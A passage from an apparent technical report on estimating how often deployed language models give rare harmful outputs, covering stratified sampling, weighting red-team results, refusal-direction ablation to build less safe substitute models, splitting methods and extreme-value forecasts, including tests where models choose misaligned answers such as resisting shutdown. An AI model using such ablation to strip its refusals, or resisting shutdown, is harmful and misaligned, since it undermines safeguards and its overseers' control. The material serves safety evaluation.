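share of use × √(r × (1 − r))

Here r is the stratum's failure rate, and the square root is the standard deviation of a single result. A stratum deserves more tests if it is large or if its results vary a lot. For the running example:

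| Stratum | Share of use | Standard deviation | Product | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.9989 | 0.00032 | 0.000316 | 83% |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.000045 | 12% |
| Deliberate attacks | 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.000022 | 6% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Most of the tests still go to ordinary requests, although attacks' share of the tests is about 570 times their share of the traffic. With this division, reducing the typical error to 1 per million takes about 146,000 tests, compared with 7.1 million for a simple random sample.

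Neyman's rule would assign about 121,000 of the tests to ordinary requests. A sample of that size would have about a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case the upper bound for ordinary requests would be about 250 failures a day. The rule minimizes the typical error of the estimate, so a developer who needs a low upper bound has to test many more ordinary requests than it recommends.

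Using the rule also requires knowing the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. A moderately bad guess does limited harm because of the square root. An evaluator who thought ordinary requests fail a tenth as often as they do would still give them 60% of the tests. But an evaluator who assumed they never fail would give them no tests, and so could not discover the mistake.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman's rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because learning each stratum's variance would take many labels. They instead give each stratum tests in proportion to its size. In the running example, proportional allocation alone would reduce the variance by only about 4% compared with simple random sampling, because 99.89% of the tests would still be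 ordinary requests.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro get most of their improvement by also oversampling within each stratum, using scores that indicate which items a model probably got wrong. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, where the scores predicted errors poorly, oversampling without strata did slightly worse than random sampling, but oversampling with strata did better. On another set of digits, adding strata made the estimate worse. The rarest error in these tests occurred in 0.44% of cases, so the results are weak evidence about failures rare enough to be measured per million.

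### How Pinterest samples risky posts

Pinterest's daily estimates of rule-breaking content have used a weighted design for over a year. Dobi and colleagues describe how the system gives each post a weight:

weight = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky posts, and is 1 in production. The small constant ε is a floor.

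To draw m posts, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −ln(U)/weight, and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. A post with a large weight tends to get a small result, so it is more likely to enter the sample. The system can do this in one pass through the day's posts, without holding them all in memory.

The risk scores only affect how likely a post is to be sampled. A separate language model labels whether each sampled post broke a rule. If the risk scores were also the labels, their errors would carry over directly into the estimate. Instead, inaccurate scores mainly make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the scores progressively less accurate. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence intervals became 27% and then 63% wider.

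The floor keeps every post eligible, however harmless it looks. Posts without a score yet, such as very new ones, get a substitute like the day's median score.

In production, the weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. The daily samples range from about 10,000 to 100,000 posts, depending on the policy.

A developer could sample conversations in the same way, but the floor gives limited protection when the classifier misses risky ones. In the running example, suppose an evaluator gives risky conversations a weight of 1 and ordinary ones a weight of 0.001, then draws 10,000. About half the sample would be risky, compared with about 11 conversations in a simple random sample. Now suppose the classifier mistakes 100 attacks for ordinary requests, and these attacks cause five of the day's failures.

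About one sample in 350 would include one of those five or the day's single ordinary failure, which the weighting would count as roughly 2,100 failures. The other samples would average about 65 failures a day. The estimator is unbiased because its average over many samples is 71. But an evaluator who draws only one sample will almost certainly miss the blind spot, and will get an estimate that is far too high if they find it.

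### When the weights are too uneven

Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size gives a warning of this kind of trouble. If a is the weight that each sampled item carries in the estimate, then:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, it is the number of items. If 999 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, it is 1,999² / 1,000,999, or about 4. The item with a weight of 1,000 makes up about half of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on whether that item was a failure.

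Dobi and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 draws in which they varied γ, which sets how strongly the sample favors risky posts. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but a few posts with very large weights dominated every estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of draws, and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. They recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

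Kish's formula calculates the effective sample size from the weights alone, so it doesn't measure how well the design finds failures. In the simulation with γ at 2, the effective sample size was only 8% of the draws, yet the interval was narrower than with γ at 1. When the risk scores became less accurate, the interval widened but the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also track the number of violations found.

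For the 16,000 stratified tests in the running example, the formula gives about 10,000, which is roughly the number of ordinary requests alone. This badly understates how precisely the 6,000 risky tests measure the two risky strata, but it is about right for the upper bound, which depends almost entirely on the ordinary requests.

### Weighting a red-team set afterward

A finished red-team set has no inclusion probabilities to divide by, because nobody set them before choosing the prompts. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, describe two ways to use a statistical model instead.

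The first approach is to model how the red-team prompts were selected. The evaluator pools them with a random sample of prompts from real conversations and fits a model that predicts which set a prompt came from, using features recorded for both. The evaluator then gives each red-team prompt a pseudo-weight proportional to the odds that a prompt with its features came from real use.

The second approach is to model the failures. The evaluator uses the red team's results to predict the chance of failure from a prompt's features, then applies the predictions to real traffic and averages them. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) combines the two approaches. A doubly robust estimate is approximately right if either model is right.

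All these methods need a reference sample that represents real use and records the same features as the red-team set. They also need the features in the two samples to overlap, which *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) describes as complete overlap in the case of pseudo-weights. A model of failures can predict without overlap, but only by extrapolating to kinds of prompt missing from the data it was fitted to.

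Finally, among prompts with the same features, a prompt's chance of being in the red-team set must not depend on whether it causes a failure. Elliott and Valliant write that in most applications nobody can verify this, because there are no results for the cases left out of the sample.

Election polls show that adjustment can work well or fail badly. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers surveyed nearly 350,000 Xbox users, who were mostly white and male and leaned heavily toward Mitt Romney. They modeled voting within many small groups and weighted each group by its share of voters, which they took from exit polls of over 100,000 people. The adjusted results were accurate, but the researchers knew each person's party and 2008 vote, which are excellent predictors of voting.

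British pollsters adjusted their 2015 samples for age, sex, region and social grade and still got the election wrong. A later inquiry blamed unrepresentative samples that the adjustments hadn't corrected. Elliott and Valliant also cite a review of 19 studies that gave the same questions to random samples and to online volunteers. Only one found consistently equivalent answers, and weighting generally didn't reduce the differences much.

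Red-team prompts are a harder case than either poll. Suppose an evaluator matches prompts to real conversations on topic, language and length. The red team sent 40 short English prompts about chemistry, and two of them produced harmful outputs. The service receives 50,000 matching conversations a day, nearly all of them about homework. Each red-team prompt would then stand for 1,250 real conversations, and the two successes would become 2,500 failures a day. This group alone would put the estimate at 35 times the true total for the whole service.

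The missing feature is the user's intent. A classifier could try to infer it, but skilled attackers disguise their intent, and attacks often work because of the disguise. Doubly robust methods don't help if both models lack the same feature.

Searching for prompts that produce harmful outputs, or keeping only those that did, makes the problem worse because a prompt's inclusion in the test set then depends on the model's output. Two prompts with identical features can have very different chances of inclusion because only one of them produces a harmful output. The evaluator can't model this selection from a random sample of real conversations, which contains no information about how the test prompts were chosen.

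There is also no overlap if the red team sent only attacks. A model trained on those attacks to predict failures has to extrapolate to the other 99.89% of the traffic. If it predicted a failure rate of one in 100,000 for that traffic instead of one in 10 million, the estimated total would rise from 71 to about 170 failures a day.

Elliott and Valliant advise against using nonrandom samples for critical estimates unless the researcher is reasonably certain that the available features account for how the sample was selected. They see little reason to add a nonrandom sample to a random one that is already large enough. A red-team set could meet their standard if the team had drawn its prompts from a list at random, with known probabilities, and kept every result, but it would then be an ordinary weighted sample.

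### Using the red team's result for attacks only

A red team's success rate can still be evidence about one stratum, deliberate attacks. The evaluator uses real traffic to estimate that stratum's share and measures the other strata by random sampling.

Attacks are easier to count than failures, because the running example has 14 times as many attacks as failures. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 attacks, giving a 95% interval of 810 to 1,220 attacks a day. This assumes the evaluator can recognize attacks. A classifier that finds attacks makes the same two kinds of mistake as a grader, so its count needs the same correction.

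The red team succeeded in 50 of its 1,000 attempts, so the 95% interval for its own success rate is 3.7% to 6.5%, if the attempts were independent. Real attackers may be less skilled. Suppose the evaluator judges that their success rate is at least 1% and no higher than the top of the red team's interval. Adding the random samples for the other two strata gives a range:

| Stratum | Evidence | Failures a day, low | Failures a day, high |
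|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | 810 to 1,220 a day, of which 1% to 6.5% succeed | 8 | 79 |
| Plain harmful requests | 10 failures in 5,000 tests | 10 | 37 |
| Ordinary requests | no failures in 3 million tests | 0 | 10 |
| All conversations | – | 18 | 126 |

The deployed rate would then be between 1.8 and 12.6 per million. Adding up the low figures and the high figures separately makes this range wider than sampling error alone would justify. But the 1% and the 6.5% are partly judgments, so the range is not a 95% confidence interval. A developer who publishes it should say where those two figures came from.

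The evaluator could check them by having the new model answer the 100 real attacks found in the traffic. If five succeeded, the 95% interval for real attackers would be 1.6% to 11%. That would justify raising the low figure, but it would also suggest that 6.5% might be too low. But people wrote those attacks for the old model and will change them once they can try the new one, so a red team that has worked on the new model may be a better guide to what attackers will find.

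If the evaluator had tested only 10,000 ordinary requests instead of 3 million, the top of the range would be about 3,100 failures a day, nearly all from conversations unlike any the red team tried.

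## Measuring output probabilities too small to sample directly

Choosing and weighting prompts correctly doesn't help if their harmful answers are too rare to appear in the test. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, an evaluator needs to sample about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. Several methods estimate such probabilities from far fewer answers, but most need access to the model's internal calculations, which usually only developers have.

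### An artificial version of the problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem simple enough to check. They estimated how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as hexadecimal digits, or "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters. The models had one, two or four layers and always picked the most probable token, so only the inputs were random.

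Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. The best methods searched for inputs that raised the target token's score and weighted the results to correct for the search. Other methods recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them. One such method split each input's activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,000 sets of activations into about 4 billion.

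Searching did better in these tests, but it can fail where extrapolation works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which carried out the research, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

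ARC also calls its setting unrealistic, because a filter could easily block a single dangerous token and the harms people worry about involve many tokens. Most later work therefore fixes the prompt and estimates the chance that a whole answer is harmful.

### Sampling from a less safe model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to do this with a less safe substitute for the tested model:

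1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and take the difference between its average activations on the two sets. This difference is a "refusal direction", which is strong when the model is about to refuse.
2. Partly remove that direction from the activations while the model writes. The resulting substitute gives harmful answers much more often.
3. Sample answers from the substitute and have a grader judge them.
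4. Count each harmful answer as its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the substitute, and divide the total by the number of answers sampled.

The last step uses the same weighting as for oversampled prompts. Both probabilities are easy to calculate from the models' token probabilities.

Suppose a tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Some of its harmful answers open with "Sure", but most open with a warning that the request is illegal. Here are two invented substitutes:

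| Answer | Tested model | Good substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, opens with "Sure" | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Harmful, opens with a warning | 9 in 100,000 | 45% | 0.01% |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 50% | about 50% |

The good substitute makes both kinds of harmful answer 5,000 times as common, so each harmful answer counts as 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers would be harmful, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Its typical error would be about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need 5 million answers to be that precise.

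Real substitutes save much less sampling than this. On the 313 plainly harmful requests used in the repeated-sampling experiment, the method matched estimates from 10,000 direct answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

That comparison left out every request for which none of the 10,000 direct answers was harmful, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest outputs, where direct sampling is least practical. For one request to Phi-4, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated a probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

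The method also doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. In the example, the substitute gives harmless answers half as often as the tested model, so each harmless answer has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer among the 500, that mistake would add 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true probability.

### When the substitute misses a kind of failure

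The poor substitute would give a wrong estimate, even though the test seems to be going well because about half the answers are harmful. Nearly all the harmful answers open with "Sure", and each of those counts as only 0.00002. In 95% of tests with 500 answers, no harmful answer that opens with a warning would appear, and the estimate would be about one in 100,000, ten times too low. If one did appear, it would count as 0.9, and the estimate would be about 18 times too high.

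The estimate is still unbiased, but its typical error is four times the true probability, hardly better than the error from 500 direct answers.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains why the results may not reveal it. In the usual test with the poor substitute, all the observed harmful answers have the same weight. An effective sample size calculated from those weights would look perfect because it can't include answers that never appeared.

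One safeguard is to blend the tested model's probabilities into the substitute's at every token. *Estimating Tail Risks* does this, and its method can also switch back to the tested model after the first part of the answer. Blending ensures that the substitute can produce anything the tested model can, but the weights can still be very large. If the tested model contributes a tenth of the probability at each of 20 tokens, the only guaranteed limit on an answer's weight is 10^20. Drawing a tenth of the complete answers from the tested model would limit every weight to 10, just as drawing a tenth of the tests from real use limits prompt weights to 10.

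Yang and colleagues instead train the substitute. They reward it for moving toward the rare output and penalize it for departing from the tested model, and the penalty grows when the observed weights become uneven. The reward must be based on a signal that works before the output has ever appeared. If the output is an AI agent deleting important data without permission, the signal might reward every attempt to issue a delete command. Including failed attempts wastes some samples, but a signal that omitted one way of deleting data could cause under-coverage.

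They tested the method mainly on events whose true probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as a particular word or piece of a word appearing anywhere in the output. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training compute. But with 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the typical 95% range of error was a factor of about 16. The events were much easier to define than harm, so the 800-fold gain may not carry over to harmful answers.

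*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of building a substitute. The program repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors unusual answers. It runs this process with weaker and stronger versions of the rule and combines the results using weights. The paper uses the method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

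### Splitting a rare event into commoner steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of steps, each common enough to measure, and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon only after it begins to comply and then starts to describe a method. An evaluator could start 1,000 answers, keep those that reach the first step, and copy them until there are 1,000 again. The model would then continue each copy separately, and the evaluator would repeat the process at the next step.

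| Step | Chance of reaching it from the last step | Answers that reach it out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Begins to comply | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Starts to describe a method | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Gives usable instructions | 1 in 50 | 20 |

The estimate from 3,000 partial answers is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 100,000. If the results at each step were independent, the typical error would be about 41%, and direct sampling would need about 600,000 answers to match that error. In practice the reduction in sampling is smaller, because the 1,000 copies after the first step share only ten openings.

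The method assumes that every harmful output passes through every step. If the model sometimes opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway, the evaluator discards those answers at the first step, and the estimate is too low.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Parulekar and Liu worked with the model's activations instead of text, and scored each set of activations by how close the target token was to being the model's top choice. At each level, their program discarded the sets with the lowest scores, copied the others and changed the copies slightly. It accepted only changes that kept a copy's score above the current level, and it favored activations plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs.

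The estimate depends on that fitted distribution, and some of the activations the program explores may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu compared accuracy at a fixed budget, so their results don't measure how many samples their method saves. Their method often beat the earlier ones, but the ranking depended on how they scored the errors. They tested it only on Wu and Hilton's small models, and whether it works on large ones is unknown.

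### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble also copies promising partial answers, but it doesn't discard every answer that misses a step. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with many partial answers of equal weight and pauses at intervals to group similar ones. At each pause, it copies or drops answers so that every group has roughly the same number, then divides each group's total weight equally among its answers. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

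Suppose that at the first pause 990 of 1,000 partial answers are refusing and ten are complying. The program randomly keeps 500 refusals and makes 500 copies in total of the ten complying answers. The refusals still have 99% of the weight, and the complying answers have 1%, or 0.00002 each. If one complying answer in 50 turns out harmful and no refusal does, about ten answers will be harmful, with a total weight of 0.0002. Direct sampling of 1,000 answers would usually find no harmful ones.

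The tested model writes all the text, and the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but bad groups can make it very imprecise. Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of grouping on a small story-writing model, using a story opening that led to toxic text 1.24 times in 100,000. They ran each version 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

| Grouping | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
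|---|---|
| By the model's activations, then by a toxicity score (best version) | 2.16 times |
| By the toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.18 times |

The toxicity score did badly on its own, probably because a story's first few words rarely show whether it will become toxic. Even the best version only about halved the number of samples needed. Liu and colleagues also ran the method from *Estimating Tail Risks* on the same story opening. They don't report its efficiency, but the spread of its estimates implies that it was about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling. A method that cuts the number of samples needed 10- to 20-fold on one set of prompts may not reduce it at all on another.

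Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimate from their best versions was closer to the true probability than the steered model's. This is weak evidence, because they estimated the "true" probability from about a million direct samples, which would have contained only 13 toxic stories. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000 and includes both methods' averages.

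On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's estimates were again closer than the steered model's in the three categories that Liu and colleagues highlight. Outputs in those categories occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of direct answers, so ordinary sampling would have worked about as well for the more common ones.

A clearer advantage is that an evaluator can reuse the samples if the definition of harm widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off on another story opening, the true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates of the new rate from the old samples were 58% too low for the steered method, but within about 2% for ensembles that grouped by activations. The steered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and missed many of the milder ones.

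### Extrapolating from blended models

A third approach measures how often blends of the tested model and a less safe variant give harmful answers, then extrapolates to the tested model itself. Both models score every possible next token, and the software combines the scores:

blended score = α × tested model's score + (1 − α) × less safe model's score

At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the tested one. The evaluator samples answers at several values of α where harmful ones are still fairly common. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the rates and extends it to α = 1. In an invented example, the rate falls tenfold with each step:

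| α | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.01% (extrapolated) |

The calculation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last measurement. If the rate fell a hundredfold over the last step instead of tenfold, the estimate would be ten times too high. Extrapolation also magnifies sampling errors. An evaluator who used only the first two rows and measured 1.3% instead of 1% at α = 0.6 would get an estimate 2.2 times too high.

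On Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, the method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also did better than weighting answers from the less safe variant. The test used harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and the method had to distinguish requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would always refuse. This is easier than measuring a probability, because a method could rank the requests correctly even if all its probabilities were ten times too high.

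The method can also miss some kinds of harmful answers. For example, the less safe variant might nearly always open its harmful answers with "Sure", while the tested model opens most of its own with a warning. The rates in the blends would then mostly reflect answers that open with "Sure", and the line could give an estimate far below the tested model's true rate.

### Scoring estimates of small probabilities

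To compare these methods, researchers need a score for how wrong an estimate is. The ordinary squared error, (estimate − truth)², hardly distinguishes one in a million from one in a billion, because both are so close to zero. Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring it fixes this, but then overestimates get by far the largest penalties. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which does the opposite:

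loss = truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1

Parulekar and Liu devised a loss with an adjustable balance. Here are the penalties for three wrong estimates:

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Itakura–Saito loss | Parulekar and Liu's loss, balanced setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite | large but finite |
| A tenth of the truth | 0.81 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Ten times the truth | 81 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

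A method that always reports zero has a lower squared relative error than one that is always ten times too high, so this metric is a poor way to choose a safety test. A developer who overestimates a harmful output's probability may delay a release or spend too much on safeguards, while one who underestimates it may release a model that harms people. Zero is worse than other underestimates because it implies that the output will never occur, however many people use the model, and because multiplying it by ten to be cautious still gives zero.

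The Itakura–Saito loss can't rank methods that sometimes report zero, because a single zero makes the total loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula chosen to minimize the loss, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Choosing the formula required the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. Parulekar and Liu instead added a small constant inside the loss, which keeps the penalty for zero finite without changing the estimates.

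The choice of loss function can change which method has the lowest loss. With the balanced setting, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations did better, because it tends to overestimate.

### How often people send the prompts

None of these methods measures how often people send the prompts. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 causes about one failure every ten days if people send it 1,000 times a day, and about ten failures a day if they send it 100,000 times. *Estimating Tail Risks* used fixed lists of requests and suggests that future work should model the prompts people really send.

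An evaluator with access to the logs could instead estimate the deployed rate per response by drawing prompts at random, estimating each one's elicitation probability and averaging the results. But at 500 answers per prompt, testing 10,000 ordinary requests from the running example would require 5 million answers, more than the 3 million single-answer tests needed to bring the upper bound for those requests down to ten failures a day.

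The benefit also depends on how the risk is spread across requests. If every ordinary request had the same one-in-10-million chance of failing, an accurate estimate for any one of them would give the overall rate. If one request in 10 million always failed and the rest never did, an evaluator who measured 10,000 requests perfectly would almost certainly get zero for all of them.

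## Forecasting the riskiest prompts from a smaller test set

Suppose an evaluator has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts, and the highest is 0.1%. The deployed model may receive 100,000 prompts of the same sort, and the riskiest of those will probably have a higher elicitation probability than any prompt in the test. Anthropic's method for forecasting rare behaviors estimates how much higher by measuring how quickly risk rises among the worst test prompts and assuming that the pattern continues.

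### Fitting and extending the line

The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and assign each a rarity. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as roughly one in 1,000, the next as one in 500, and the tenth as one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithms of their rarities.
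5. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as one in 100,000 for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, and convert the score there back to a probability.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. A line through these two points gives:

| Rarity | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
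| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 (forecast) |
| 1 in a million | −1.07 | 0.05 (forecast) |

The measured probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so making the prompt ten times rarer multiplied the exponent by 3/4. Another tenfold increase in rarity gives 10^−2.25, or about 0.006, and one more gives 10^−1.69, or about 0.02.

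The second logarithm keeps the forecast probabilities below 1. A line fitted to log p would reach a probability of 1 at one in a million and an impossible 10 at one in 10 million. Multiplying the exponent by 3/4 instead brings it closer to zero without reaching it.

Small errors in the test grow as the line is extended further. If the one-in-1,000 prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt would be 0.06 instead of 0.02.

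### Why the scores might follow a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. One of its main theorems states that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x is:

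1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the distribution's location and β its spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for tiny ε. The chance of exceeding x is therefore about e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is about −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. If the highest of many prompts' scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores has the same straight-line form.

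The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies to a language model. Anthropic's researchers chose the Gumbel by analogy with training. As developers use more computing power to train a model, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Trying more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so the researchers expected a similar line. This intuition isn't a proof, and the main evidence for the method is how accurate its forecasts were.

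### Forecasts of misuse and misaligned choices

For the misuse tests, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

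In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would output one specific sentence containing the dangerous information. The researchers could calculate p exactly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers. But a model can word the same information in many other ways, so p is usually lower than the probability of a harmful answer.

The tests of misaligned choices used about 100,000 system prompts that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. The model then answered 107 two-choice questions, for example, about whether to resist being shut down. Here p was the probability that it picked the misaligned answer.

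The researchers compared their line with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the test scores. The errors below are geometric averages, so an error of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the line | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: riskiest prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
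| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned choices: riskiest system prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The bell curve does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are little help in predicting the worst ones. It underestimated the riskiest misuse prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. For misaligned choices, the line underestimated the riskiest prompt 24% of the time.

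The size of the test set partly explains why the 47-fold error looks so much worse than Anthropic's headline result, that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The typical error was about 105-fold with 100 test prompts and 22-fold with 1,000. The errors were also very uneven. Across all test set sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 47-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average gap between forecast and actual probability was less than 0.02.

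A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harmful answers. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a word that suggested harm. Their forecasts of how often the riskiest prompt would produce such answers were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when they assumed that no prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test set. When no test prompt had produced such answers at least 50% of the time but a later prompt did, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases.

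For misaligned choices, the line's advantage over the bell curve was also smaller when no test system prompt had made the model favor the misaligned answer, which is when a forecast would matter most. In those cases, the average error was 14 percentage points for the line and 18 for the bell curve. Multiple-choice answers may differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

### The prompts must come from the same source

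In all these experiments, the researchers randomly divided one pool of prompts into a test set and a larger set representing deployment. The results therefore show how well the method works for a larger number of prompts, but don't test it on different kinds of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and suggests drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, though neither would account for attackers who adapt to the new model.

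A forecast from a red team's 1,000 attacks estimates the best attack that the same team would find in, say, 100,000 attempts. The service in the running example receives 100,000 attacks in 100 days, but the forecast applies to those attacks only if real attackers write prompts the way the red team does.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used the elicitation probabilities of a random 30% of its reworded requests to predict accurately how likely the worst of the others was to exceed various thresholds. But a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the result is also little evidence of how well the method would work on new requests.

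The deployed rate is an average over all prompts, so even an accurate forecast of the riskiest prompt is not enough to estimate it. In the worked example, the one prompt in 100,000 with a 2% chance of failure adds only about 0.2 failures per million uses. The rest of the rate comes from less risky prompts, which are far more common.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three main parts and a remainder that is small for some distributions and large for others.

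The method assumes that the highest of 1,000 scores has a rarity of one in 1,000, but its true rarity varies by chance. On a logarithmic scale, it averages about one in 1,800, while the tenth-highest score averages close to its assumed one in 100. The method therefore plots the top score as more common than it typically is, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too high on average. This may be why Anthropic's researchers found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extended the line.

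The true scores may not follow a straight line. The forecast is too high if they rise more slowly than the line at greater rarities, and too low if they rise faster.

The forecast can be far too low if the test set misses a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one deployed prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that produces a harmful output half the time. A random test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, but 100,000 deployed prompts will contain about ten. If the other prompts follow the line in the worked example, the forecast gives the riskiest of the 100,000 a 2% chance of producing a harmful output, when the actual chance is 50%. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the other prompts' scores contain no information about the trick.

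Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on 85,601 real WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. They based the score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with public weights, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3 family, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

For each of the eleven models, the median forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

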